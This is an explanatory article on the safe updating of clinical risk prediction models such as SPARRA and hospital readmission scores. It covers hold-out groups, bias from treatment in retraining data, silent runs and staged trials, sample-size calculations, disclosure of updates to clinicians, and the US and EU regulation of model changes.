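Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating*, look for the best number of patients to hold out when updating a risk score. Holding out more patients leaves more people without the score, but holding out fewer makes it less accurate for everyone else. The researchers set out conditions under which a single best number exists and give methods for estimating it, using a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy, as an example. They conclude that holding patients out is a safe and practical way to update a score.

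Whether the hold-out is worth doing depends on the alternative. If 10,000 patients are like those in the example, switching all of them to the retrained score causes 2,000 extra admissions, while holding out 1,000 causes 200. But the health service could also keep the old score, which would cause no extra admissions. The hold-out is justified only if the new version will prevent enough admissions among other patients to make up for those 200.

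Holding out a patient also raises their risk by exactly as much as the bias the hold-out would correct, so hold-outs do the least harm where they are least needed. If help cut the risk only from 40% to 38%, withholding it would add two admissions per 100 patients, and a model retrained on everyone would be wrong by 2 percentage points.

*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) uses four principles of medical ethics to discuss leaving some patients without a score. The principles are doing good, avoiding harm, respecting patients' choices and treating people fairly. The first two conflict because the patients held out bear the risk, while later patients get most of the benefit. Respecting choice is difficult with a score like SPARRA because a patient who doesn't know she has a score can hardly agree to go without one. Fairness affects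 how to choose the group. Leaving out a single region would be simple, but its residents would bear all the risk and their records might not represent the rest of the country.

The Vallejos Group, whose members also worked on this question, adds the test of equipoise, which clinical trials normally have to meet. It requires doctors to be unsure which group will do better. A health service that tells GPs its score helps patients can't easily claim to be unsure. But if no trial has shown that the score prevents admissions, the doubt is real, and a hold-out could settle it.

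GPs' reactions could spoil the method. A GP might take a missing score to mean low risk, or might give the patient extra attention because of it. A GP who had used version 3 for ten years would probably recognize many high-risk patients without it. In each case, the records would no longer show what happens to patients unaffected by the score.

### Accounting for the help, or fixing it in advance

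Developers could instead keep everyone's score and correct for the help statistically. If they knew that a patient had received a home-care visit because of her score, and that such visits halve readmission risk, they could adjust her observed risk of 20% back to 40%. They would need a record of who got help and why, and a sound estimate of the help's effect.

Scotland has neither for SPARRA. Liley and colleagues had GPs' prescriptions but no other data from general practice, because the country doesn't collect the rest centrally. Their records would therefore miss a GP's phone call, home visit or care plan. Hospitals are better placed because a readmission programme can log every nurse's call. But if every high-risk patient gets a call, the hospital has no similar patients to compare them with and can't easily estimate the calls' effect.

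The 2020 paper also considers controlling the help patients receive, so that a given score always leads to the same action. This suits a hospital that automatically puts high-scoring patients on a call list, but it is less suitable for SPARRA. There, GPs and patients decide together what to do, and Liley and colleagues stress that the score should not replace a GP's judgement.

Closely monitoring a new model does not replace these remedies. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed letting developers update medical models if they had a way to monitor performance. The 2020 paper describes this approach as potentially seriously flawed. In the running example, the retrained score passes every test before launch, and monitoring would reveal the problem only after patients had lost their help and been admitted to hospital.

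### Showing GPs the higher of two scores

Liley and colleagues propose keeping version 3 of SPARRA alongside version 4. Ideally, a GP would act on the version 3 score before looking at the version 4 score and acting on that, because version 4 was trained in that situation. They consider this impractical for a busy GP and suggest showing only the higher of the two scores. If a patient scored 40% on version 3 and 20% on version 4, the GP would see 40%, and she would keep the help she gets because of that score.

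Using the higher of the two versions' scores is slightly less accurate than using version 4 alone, in both AUC and calibration, because it can only raise a patient's predicted risk. It would also give GPs more work, since at any fixed threshold they would see everyone whom either version flags. If a health service combined the two lists of 50,000, the new list would have at least 54,000 names.

Liley and colleagues designed this rule to deal with biased data, but it also makes the update more compatible with what GPs have learned. Version 4 would still flag every patient whom version 3 flagged, so a GP who relied on a high score as a reason to act could keep doing so. Any new errors would be false alarms. However, version 4 could never correct version 3's false alarms, and a GP who took reassurance from low scores would see them less often.

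The rule wouldn't make updates any more transparent, because a GP who sees a single number can't tell which version produced it. It would also be hard to maintain. Public Health Scotland would have to keep running a model from 2012 every month, and if a fifth version were released, it would have to decide whether to take the highest of three scores. It isn't clear that the agency will adopt the rule, because the Vallejos Group page describes version 4 simply as replacing version 3.

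### What this means for hospital readmission models

A hospital that bought a readmission model, such as the Epic score at Duke, would normally depend on the supplier for the next version. The more staff had used the old version, and the more effective it had been, the more misleading the hospital's records would be for training a new one. Use of the score declined at Duke, so records from the later years would show little of its influence, and a model retrained on them would be fairly safe from this bias.

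At La Crosse, readmissions among high-risk patients fell from 43% to 34% during the pilot. If the tool caused the whole fall, which is doubtful, a model retrained on the pilot's records would underestimate these patients' risk by about 9 percentage points on average. Low-risk patients had a readmission rate of 6.1%, so most of the high-risk group would still rank far above them and keep their purple dots. Patients who were only just over the threshold would be the most likely to lose their dots and the help that came with them.

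Unlike a hospital that retrains a model on its own patients, a commercial supplier may have customers that never switched the score on, and their records could serve as a ready-made hold-out group. The comparison would be weaker than a random one because those hospitals may have different patients and treat them differently. Still, if patients with the same record had a 40% readmission rate where staff never saw the score and 30% where they used it, the supplier would know not to train the next version on the second group alone.

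## Testing an update and telling doctors about it

A hospital can test a new version of its readmission score in four main ways. It can run both versions on old records, run the new one on live patients while hiding its output, release it to a few wards first, or hold a trial that measures clinicians' decisions.

| Test | What the hospital can learn | What it can't learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old records | How accurate each version was on past patients, and whose predictions change | Whether the model works with live data, or how doctors respond |
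| Silent run | The same for current patients, and how many the new version would flag | How doctors respond |
| Staged release | Whether care or readmissions change on wards that have the new version | Small effects, if there are few wards |
| Decision trial | Whether clinicians choose better or worse with the new version | Whether the extra help works, unless the trial compares patients with and without it |

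### Old records and silent runs

NYU Langone ran the first two tests on the language model that reads its discharge notes, as Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe in *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*. The model was new, but a hospital could test an update in the same way.

The researchers trained the model on notes from January 2011 to May 2021 and set aside a random tenth of those notes for testing. They tested it again on notes from June to December 2021, then ran it live from January to April 2022. In the live run, the model read each discharge note when the doctor signed it, and the software stored the prediction in a database. The AUC was 0.841 on the random sample, 0.802 on the later notes and 0.787 in the live run.

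Most of the drop came from moving to later patients, so the test period matters when a hospital compares two versions. Suppose the old version was trained on patients discharged up to 2020 and the new one on patients discharged up to 2025. A random sample of records from 2021 to 2025 would favour the new version, because it was trained on other patients from the same months. A fairer test uses the most recent months, which neither version was trained on.

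The live run also showed how much work the model would create. Of 29,286 discharges, 3,271 led to a readmission, and the model flagged 82% of those. Only 20.6% of the patients it flagged were readmitted, so it must have flagged about 13,100 people, or 45% of everyone discharged. If nurses had phoned each of them, the four hospitals would have made about 110 calls a day.

Six physicians then reviewed 100 of the readmissions that the model had correctly predicted. They judged that 39 were planned and only 27 were preventable. The model had given the planned readmissions an average risk of 82%, compared with 32% for the unplanned ones. If those 100 cases were typical, about one in 18 flagged patients had a preventable readmission. An update could therefore raise the AUC just by predicting planned readmissions better, which would not help patients.

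A live test in which clinicians can't see the output is usually called a *silent run*. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes one at Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London. For six months in 2024, a model predicted how long each of 1,052 heart patients would stay, and the software hid the predictions. If doctors had seen a prediction of five days, some might have planned the discharge for day five and made the prediction come true. Showing a readmission score could instead make a correct warning look wrong, because a nurse who acts on it may prevent the readmission.

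When a hospital tests an update silently, doctors don't see the new score, but they still see the old one and may act on it. This biases the results in the same way that treatment biases retraining data. The comparison is less biased for patients whom only the new version flags, because the old score didn't prompt any help for them. If 25% of them are readmitted, compared with 10% of patients whom neither version flags, the new version is detecting real risk. Results for patients whom only the old version flags are harder to interpret, because doctors may have acted on those flags.

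A hospital also needs to know how much its score's accuracy normally varies. Jiang and colleagues found that their model's performance fluctuated from month to month and differed between departments. *Implementation and Continuous Monitoring of an Electronic Health Record* reports two years of monitoring for version 1 of Epic's readmission model at three hospitals. The AUC ranged from 0.716 to 0.760 for all patients, but from 0.676 to 0.695 for general-medicine patients. Staff could use records like these to compare a new version's first months with the old version's normal variation, with a separate comparison for general medicine.

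### Releasing an update to some wards first

In a staged release, some wards get the new version before others. If the hospital chooses the order at random, it can compare wards that have the new version with wards still waiting for it in the same month. Researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial when every ward eventually gets the new version.

The PRISMATIC trial in south Wales tested PRISM, a score for emergency admissions, by introducing it in stages. According to *Implementing emergency admission risk prediction in general practice*, all 32 general practices began without the score, and two or three received it each month over a year. During the trial, the Welsh Government began paying GPs to review patients at high risk of admission. A before-and-after study could not have separated the effect of the payments from that of the score. PRISMATIC could partly separate them because the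 payments reached practices with and without the score at the same time. The separation was imperfect because the local health board encouraged practices to use PRISM for the paid work.

Emergency admissions rose after GP practices received the PRISM risk score. NIHR's *Introducing a primary care risk prediction tool did not reduce emergency admissions* describes PRISM as apparently accurate at sorting people by risk, and suggests that local services may have been too limited to manage complex illness outside hospital. GPs also varied in how much they used the score, particularly when no payment was available. Testing PRISM only on old records or in a silent run would have shown an accurate score but given no warning of the rise in admissions.

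Hospitals can release an update to a few wards at a time. *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* describes a trial of an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on 45 wards in five hospitals. After two months without the alert, the hospitals switch it on for five randomly chosen wards at a time. The researchers keep the order secret and tell each group of wards only a month before its turn. Secrecy prevents managers from putting the wards with the keenest staff first, but a month may be short notice for staff who have to learn what an update changes.

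Both trials introduced a tool where there had been none. With an update, every ward starts with the old version, and if wards switch at different times, doctors who cover several of them would see both versions in the same week. The hospital could update a whole site at a time, or at least show the version number beside the score.

A staged release of an update would also show how long any disruption lasts. In the box-sorting game, players did worse just after an incompatible update and then adjusted. If doctors do the same, wards that switched six months ago should do better than wards that switched last month. A hospital that switched everyone on the same day couldn't tell this recovery from a seasonal change.

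### A trial of clinicians' decisions

A decision trial of an update would randomly give some clinicians the old version and others the new one. For each patient, the researchers would record what the clinician planned before seeing the score and what the clinician did after seeing it. They would then check whether the patients who were readmitted were the ones who had been offered help. Researchers don't appear to have published such a trial for a readmission score.

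Trials that use readmission scores usually don't test the scores themselves. *Effects of a Multimodal Transitional Care Intervention in Patients at High Risk* describes the Swiss TARGET-READ trial, in which researchers enrolled patients with at least 4 points on a simplified HOSPITAL score and randomly assigned them to a package of extra care or to usual care. Because every patient had a high score, the trial tested the effect of the extra care. To learn whether the score led to good choices, the researchers would have had to randomise use of the score and let clinicians decide whom to help.

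Jiang and colleagues compared their model with six physicians on 20 discharge summaries, 11 of them from patients who were readmitted. The model caught nine of these patients, while the median physician caught about half. The model and the median physician each wrongly flagged one of the nine patients who weren't readmitted. The physicians worked without the model, so the study doesn't show how they would decide with its help. A hospital could cheaply adapt the exercise to test an update by giving one group of doctors the summaries with the old scores and another group the same summaries with the new scores, but it would need far more than 20 cases.

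Studies of decision-support tools in real use are scarce more generally. Researchers seem to have asked clinicians about these tools much more often than they have observed clinicians using them. *Bridging the Gap* (Peek, Capurro and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 recent papers on putting AI decision support into clinical practice. Of these, 22 reported the views of clinicians and others, and only three examined whether a system could work in practice. The review excluded studies that looked only at patients' health outcomes, so trials may not be equally rare.

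### How many patients a test needs

An update's overall accuracy is fairly quick to check, but its effect on one group of patients can take most of a year. Suppose the old version misses 30% of the elderly patients who are later readmitted, and the hospital wants to know if the new version misses 40%. By the usual convention, the test should have a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size. If p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, the number of readmitted patients needed under each version is roughly:

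n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. With miss rates of 0.3 and 0.4, n is 7.84 × 0.45 / 0.01, or about 353.

A hospital that discharges 200 elderly patients a month, of whom 20% return, has 40 readmissions a month. It would need about nine months of discharges under the new version, plus 30 days to see whether the last patients return. It could take the 353 patients for the old version from its records. If the miss rate had risen to 40%, the new version would have missed about 35 more readmitted patients during those months than the old one would have.

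Smaller changes take much longer to detect. Detecting a rise from 30% to 35% would take about 1,370 readmitted patients under each version, or nearly three years of discharges. To test ten groups and keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%, the hospital also needs about 600 readmitted patients in each group instead of 353.

Scoring the same patients with both versions usually reduces the number. Patients whom both versions catch, or both miss, contribute nothing to the difference between the miss rates. The test depends on the patients whose result changes. Let b be the share of readmitted patients whom only the new version misses, and c the share whom only the old version misses. The number needed is then about:

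n = [1.96√(b + c) + 0.84√(b + c − (b − c)²)]² / (b − c)²

In each row below, the miss rate rises by 10 percentage points.

| Only the new version misses | Only the old version misses | Readmitted patients needed | Months at 40 a month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0% | 76 | 2 |
| 15% | 5% | 155 | 4 |
| 25% | 15% | 311 | 8 |

The more the two versions agree, the fewer patients the hospital needs. Even if their errors were unrelated, it would need only about half as many patients as with two separate groups, because each patient counts for both versions.

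Hospitals can also use this method to test an update before doctors see it. The hospital in the example has about 480 elderly readmissions a year, so last year's records would be enough for any row in the table. A four-month silent run would be enough for the second row.

A hospital can't use the same shortcut to test decisions on the ward, because a doctor decides about each patient once, after seeing one version of the score. The trial therefore has to compare different patients. Doctors' own judgement also makes the effect smaller. Suppose they help every flagged patient and half of the readmitted patients whom the score misses. If the score goes from missing 30% of readmitted patients to missing 40%, the share who go without help rises from 15% to 20%. Detecting that rise would take about 900 readmitted patients with each version, or almost four years of elderly discharges at this hospital.

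If the trial assigned whole wards instead of individual patients, it would need even more patients, because those on the same ward tend to get similar care. The total grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per ward and ρ measures how alike they are. With 20 readmitted patients per ward and a ρ of 0.02, the factor is 1.38, which turns 900 patients into about 1,240. A trial of decisions would therefore probably need several hospitals.

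A single hospital could still watch for changes in how much doctors rely on the tool by checking each month how often they refer flagged patients for help. It wouldn't have to wait to see which patients are readmitted.

### Update cards

Even a well-tested update can mislead a doctor who doesn't know what changed. Hatherley discusses *update cards*, short documents that describe a new version's accuracy, training data, limitations and biases for users. In a card for a readmission score, the developer might report that it added patients from 2024 and 2025 to the training data, that the AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.71, and that the new version misses 40% of readmissions among patients over 75, up from 30%.

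The last of those facts would be the most useful on a ward. But Hatherley has doubts about such cards. A card describes the model as a whole, so it can't show why one patient's score changed. Developers often fail to revise their documents when they update a model, and could hardly keep the cards current if they updated it every other day.

### Lists of groups that got better or worse

In *Model ChangeLists*, Eyuboglu, Goel and colleagues (2024) propose giving users a searchable list of the groups of cases on which a model has improved or declined. They tested the idea on six updates to commercial AI services, three that label images and three that answer questions. Suppliers had told users very little about such updates. Microsoft's note for one of them mentioned only "general performance and AI quality improvements".

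To build each list, the researchers scored the same cases with the old and new versions. Software then grouped similar cases on which the versions performed differently and suggested a description for each group, such as "black-and-white photographs". For some groups, a person labelled a sample of the images to check the description.

Eyuboglu and colleagues found 63 cases in which an image service had become significantly worse on a particular group. After one update, Google's service was more accurate overall, but its accuracy at detecting stop signs fell by more than 60 percentage points. One of the three image services became slightly less accurate overall, so the researchers are wrong to present all 63 declines as hidden by an overall improvement. The declines they found in the question-answering services were not statistically significant.

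Even a long list can leave out most of what changed. The groups explained between 5% and 17% of the variation in how the image updates affected individual cases. A doctor who looked up "patients with kidney disease" and found no entry couldn't conclude that the new version was safe for those patients.

Finding the groups would be easier with readmission scores, because hospitals already record age, diagnosis and ward and could choose the groups in advance instead of relying on software to discover them. But hospitals have far fewer cases. Eyuboglu and colleagues had about 1.6 million pairs of images and labels, while the hospital in the earlier example has 480 elderly readmissions a year, and many groups would be smaller.

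The researchers showed a list to eight people: two engineers, two product managers, two data scientists and two open-source developers. All eight said that such a list could persuade them not to adopt an update, but one doubted that suppliers would keep the old version running for customers who preferred it. A hospital could face the same problem. Knowing that an update is worse for elderly patients is of limited use if the supplier switches off the old version, though the hospital could still warn its doctors.

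### Explanations that compare two versions

Update cards and lists describe groups, but a doctor may want to know why one patient's risk is lower than a matching patient's was last month. Hatherley calls this kind of explanation a *bi-factual explanation* because it compares two things that actually happened. Most explanation software explains only the tool's current version.

For a point score such as LACE, the screen can show exactly what changed by listing the items whose points are different. For the language model at NYU Langone, which has 109 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its output), software could only estimate which parts of a discharge note influenced each version.

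Hatherley warns that these estimates may be convincing without being correct. He cites research in which explanation software produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models. A doctor who reads that the new version "gives less weight to emergency visits" might accept the lower risk without asking whether that change is justified.

### Telling doctors only about large changes

The common objection to all these methods is that they overload clinicians. A hospital that runs 20 models and updates each one every three months would send 80 notices a year. Clinicians at Duke have already complained about seeing too many scores. Hatherley thinks extra information about updates could do more harm than good if it adds to the mental load of making a decision.

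Ferrario and Hatherley therefore propose telling users about an update only when the change passes a set threshold. The developer first chooses several measures of how well the system works and records their values at launch, m(t₀). After each update, the developer measures them again, m(tᵢ), and calculates the distance, Δ, between the two sets. If the distance exceeds the threshold, ε, users are told:

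if Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε, disclose the update

One simple way to calculate the distance is to add up the differences and ignore their signs. For an invented readmission score, the calculation might look like this:

| Measure | At launch | After the update | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUC | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| Share of readmitted patients over 75 missed | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Share of younger readmitted patients missed | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
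| Total | | | 0.14 |

With a threshold of 0.10, doctors would hear about this update. If the developer had measured only the AUC, the distance would be 0.01 and doctors wouldn't hear about it. The rule works only if the developer has already chosen the measures that matter to doctors, including separate figures for the right groups.

Chance could also trigger a warning. In a month with 40 elderly readmissions, a true miss rate of 30% could easily appear as 16% or 44%. A developer who used one month's figures and a threshold of 0.10 would send many false warnings.

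Another difficulty is that the rule compares each version with the one at launch, not with the one doctors used last week. Suppose an update makes the score worse for elderly patients, doctors learn to allow for it, and a second update restores the original model. The distance from launch is now zero, so nobody tells the doctors that their adjustment is no longer needed. And once a model has moved far from its original version, even a trivial update triggers a notice. Comparing each version with the last one that users were told about would avoid both problems.

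Ferrario and Hatherley would vary the amount of detail about an update by the reader's role. In their stroke example, emergency doctors see a banner with the date of the update and the warning "Transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from previous behaviour." One tap opens a summary of which recommendations changed and in which direction. Managers get a fuller report, and auditors get a complete log. Users also confirm that they received the notice, so the hospital can later establish who knew about the change.

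The banner is short enough to read during an emergency, but a doctor can't tell from "may differ" whether to trust the new recommendations more or less. A confirmation shows only that the doctor tapped a button, and it could shift responsibility onto her without improving her decisions.

A hospital could reduce the number of notices further by showing them only for patients whose flag differs between the two versions. At the highest switching rate in the diabetes study by Bilionis and colleagues, that would be about 70 notices per 1,000 patients. But the hospital would have to keep the old model running, and doctors might choose whichever version agreed with them.

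Nobody appears to have tested these methods on clinicians. Hatherley discusses update cards and bi-factual explanations as proposals, and Ferrario and Hatherley leave testing their notices to future work. The eight people who saw a ChangeList worked in technology, and they commented on a demonstration without using an updated model to make decisions. The closest evidence comes from the lava game, in which members of the public made better choices after watching the old and new versions play where they differed most. Developers can also penalise new errors during training so that there is less to explain, but doctors may still need to hear about the errors that remain.

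### US rules on changing a model

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Its main tool for models that change is the *predetermined change control plan*. As Ferrario and Hatherley describe it, the developer sets out which changes it expects to make and how it will make them safely, then monitors the model in use. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make those changes without applying again each time.

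A plan for a readmission score might allow yearly retraining on the same inputs if the AUC stays above 0.68 and the miss rate for patients over 75 rises by no more than 5 percentage points. The plan would not cover switching from a point score to a language model. Rotalinti and colleagues, reporting the views of an expert group hosted by the UK's medicines and devices regulator, also see such plans as a way to manage models whose data drift.

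Many readmission scores probably don't need FDA authorisation. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software for clinicians is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must work with ordinary medical information, support a clinician's judgement, and let the clinician independently review the basis for its recommendations. LACE would easily meet the last condition, but a model that reads several pages of notes might not. The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. The Act also exempts software for hospital administration, including population health management, and a hospital could argue that this exemption covers a list for follow-up calls.

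A different federal rule, HTI-1, applies to companies that supply certified electronic health records. From January 2025, it required them to give users information about their predictive tools, including each tool's purpose, measured performance and update plans. The rule would cover a readmission score from a records supplier such as Epic, but generally not one that a hospital built for itself. In December 2025, the health department proposed removing these requirements, so a hospital should check whether that change is final before relying on the rule.

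### The EU's test for a substantial modification

Before selling an AI system that the European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk, the developer must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. According to Ferrario and Hatherley, an update counts as a *substantial modification*, and requires a new assessment, if it changes the system's intended purpose. An update that the developer didn't plan for in the original assessment also counts if it affects whether the system meets the requirements.

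| Change to a readmission score | Likely result, if the score is high-risk |
| --- | --- |
| Yearly retraining that the developer planned and documented in the first assessment | No new assessment |
| Unplanned new inputs that make the score much less accurate for some patients | New assessment, if the score may no longer meet the requirements |
| Using a score designed for choosing follow-up calls to decide who can go home | New assessment, because the purpose has changed |

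Developers don't have to apply this test yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk AI may apply to a readmission score, depending on how the hospital uses it. As adopted in 2024, the Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment, or if public authorities use it to decide who is eligible for essential services, including healthcare. A score that only helps a nurse decide whom to phone first may not meet either condition. The rules are more likely to apply if a public hospital uses a score threshold to decide which patients can join a support programme.

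### Accuracy and decisions in the rules

None of these rules appears to require developers to compare clinicians' decisions before and after an update. The AI Act comes closest, because it requires human oversight as well as accuracy, and developers must monitor how a system performs in real use. A change that made it harder for doctors to override a score could therefore matter under the Act even if the model's accuracy stayed the same. But Ferrario and Hatherley point out that many updates can stay within the original assessment and still change how users should interpret the output.

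Rotalinti and colleagues describe a broader principle of medical-device regulation, which requires a developer to show that its product works as intended under normal conditions of use throughout the product's life. Normal use of a readmission score involves a doctor, so a regulator could read that principle as covering the doctor's decisions too. Until one does, a hospital that wants its supplier to test an update's effect on decisions as well as its accuracy will probably have to write that requirement into the contract.
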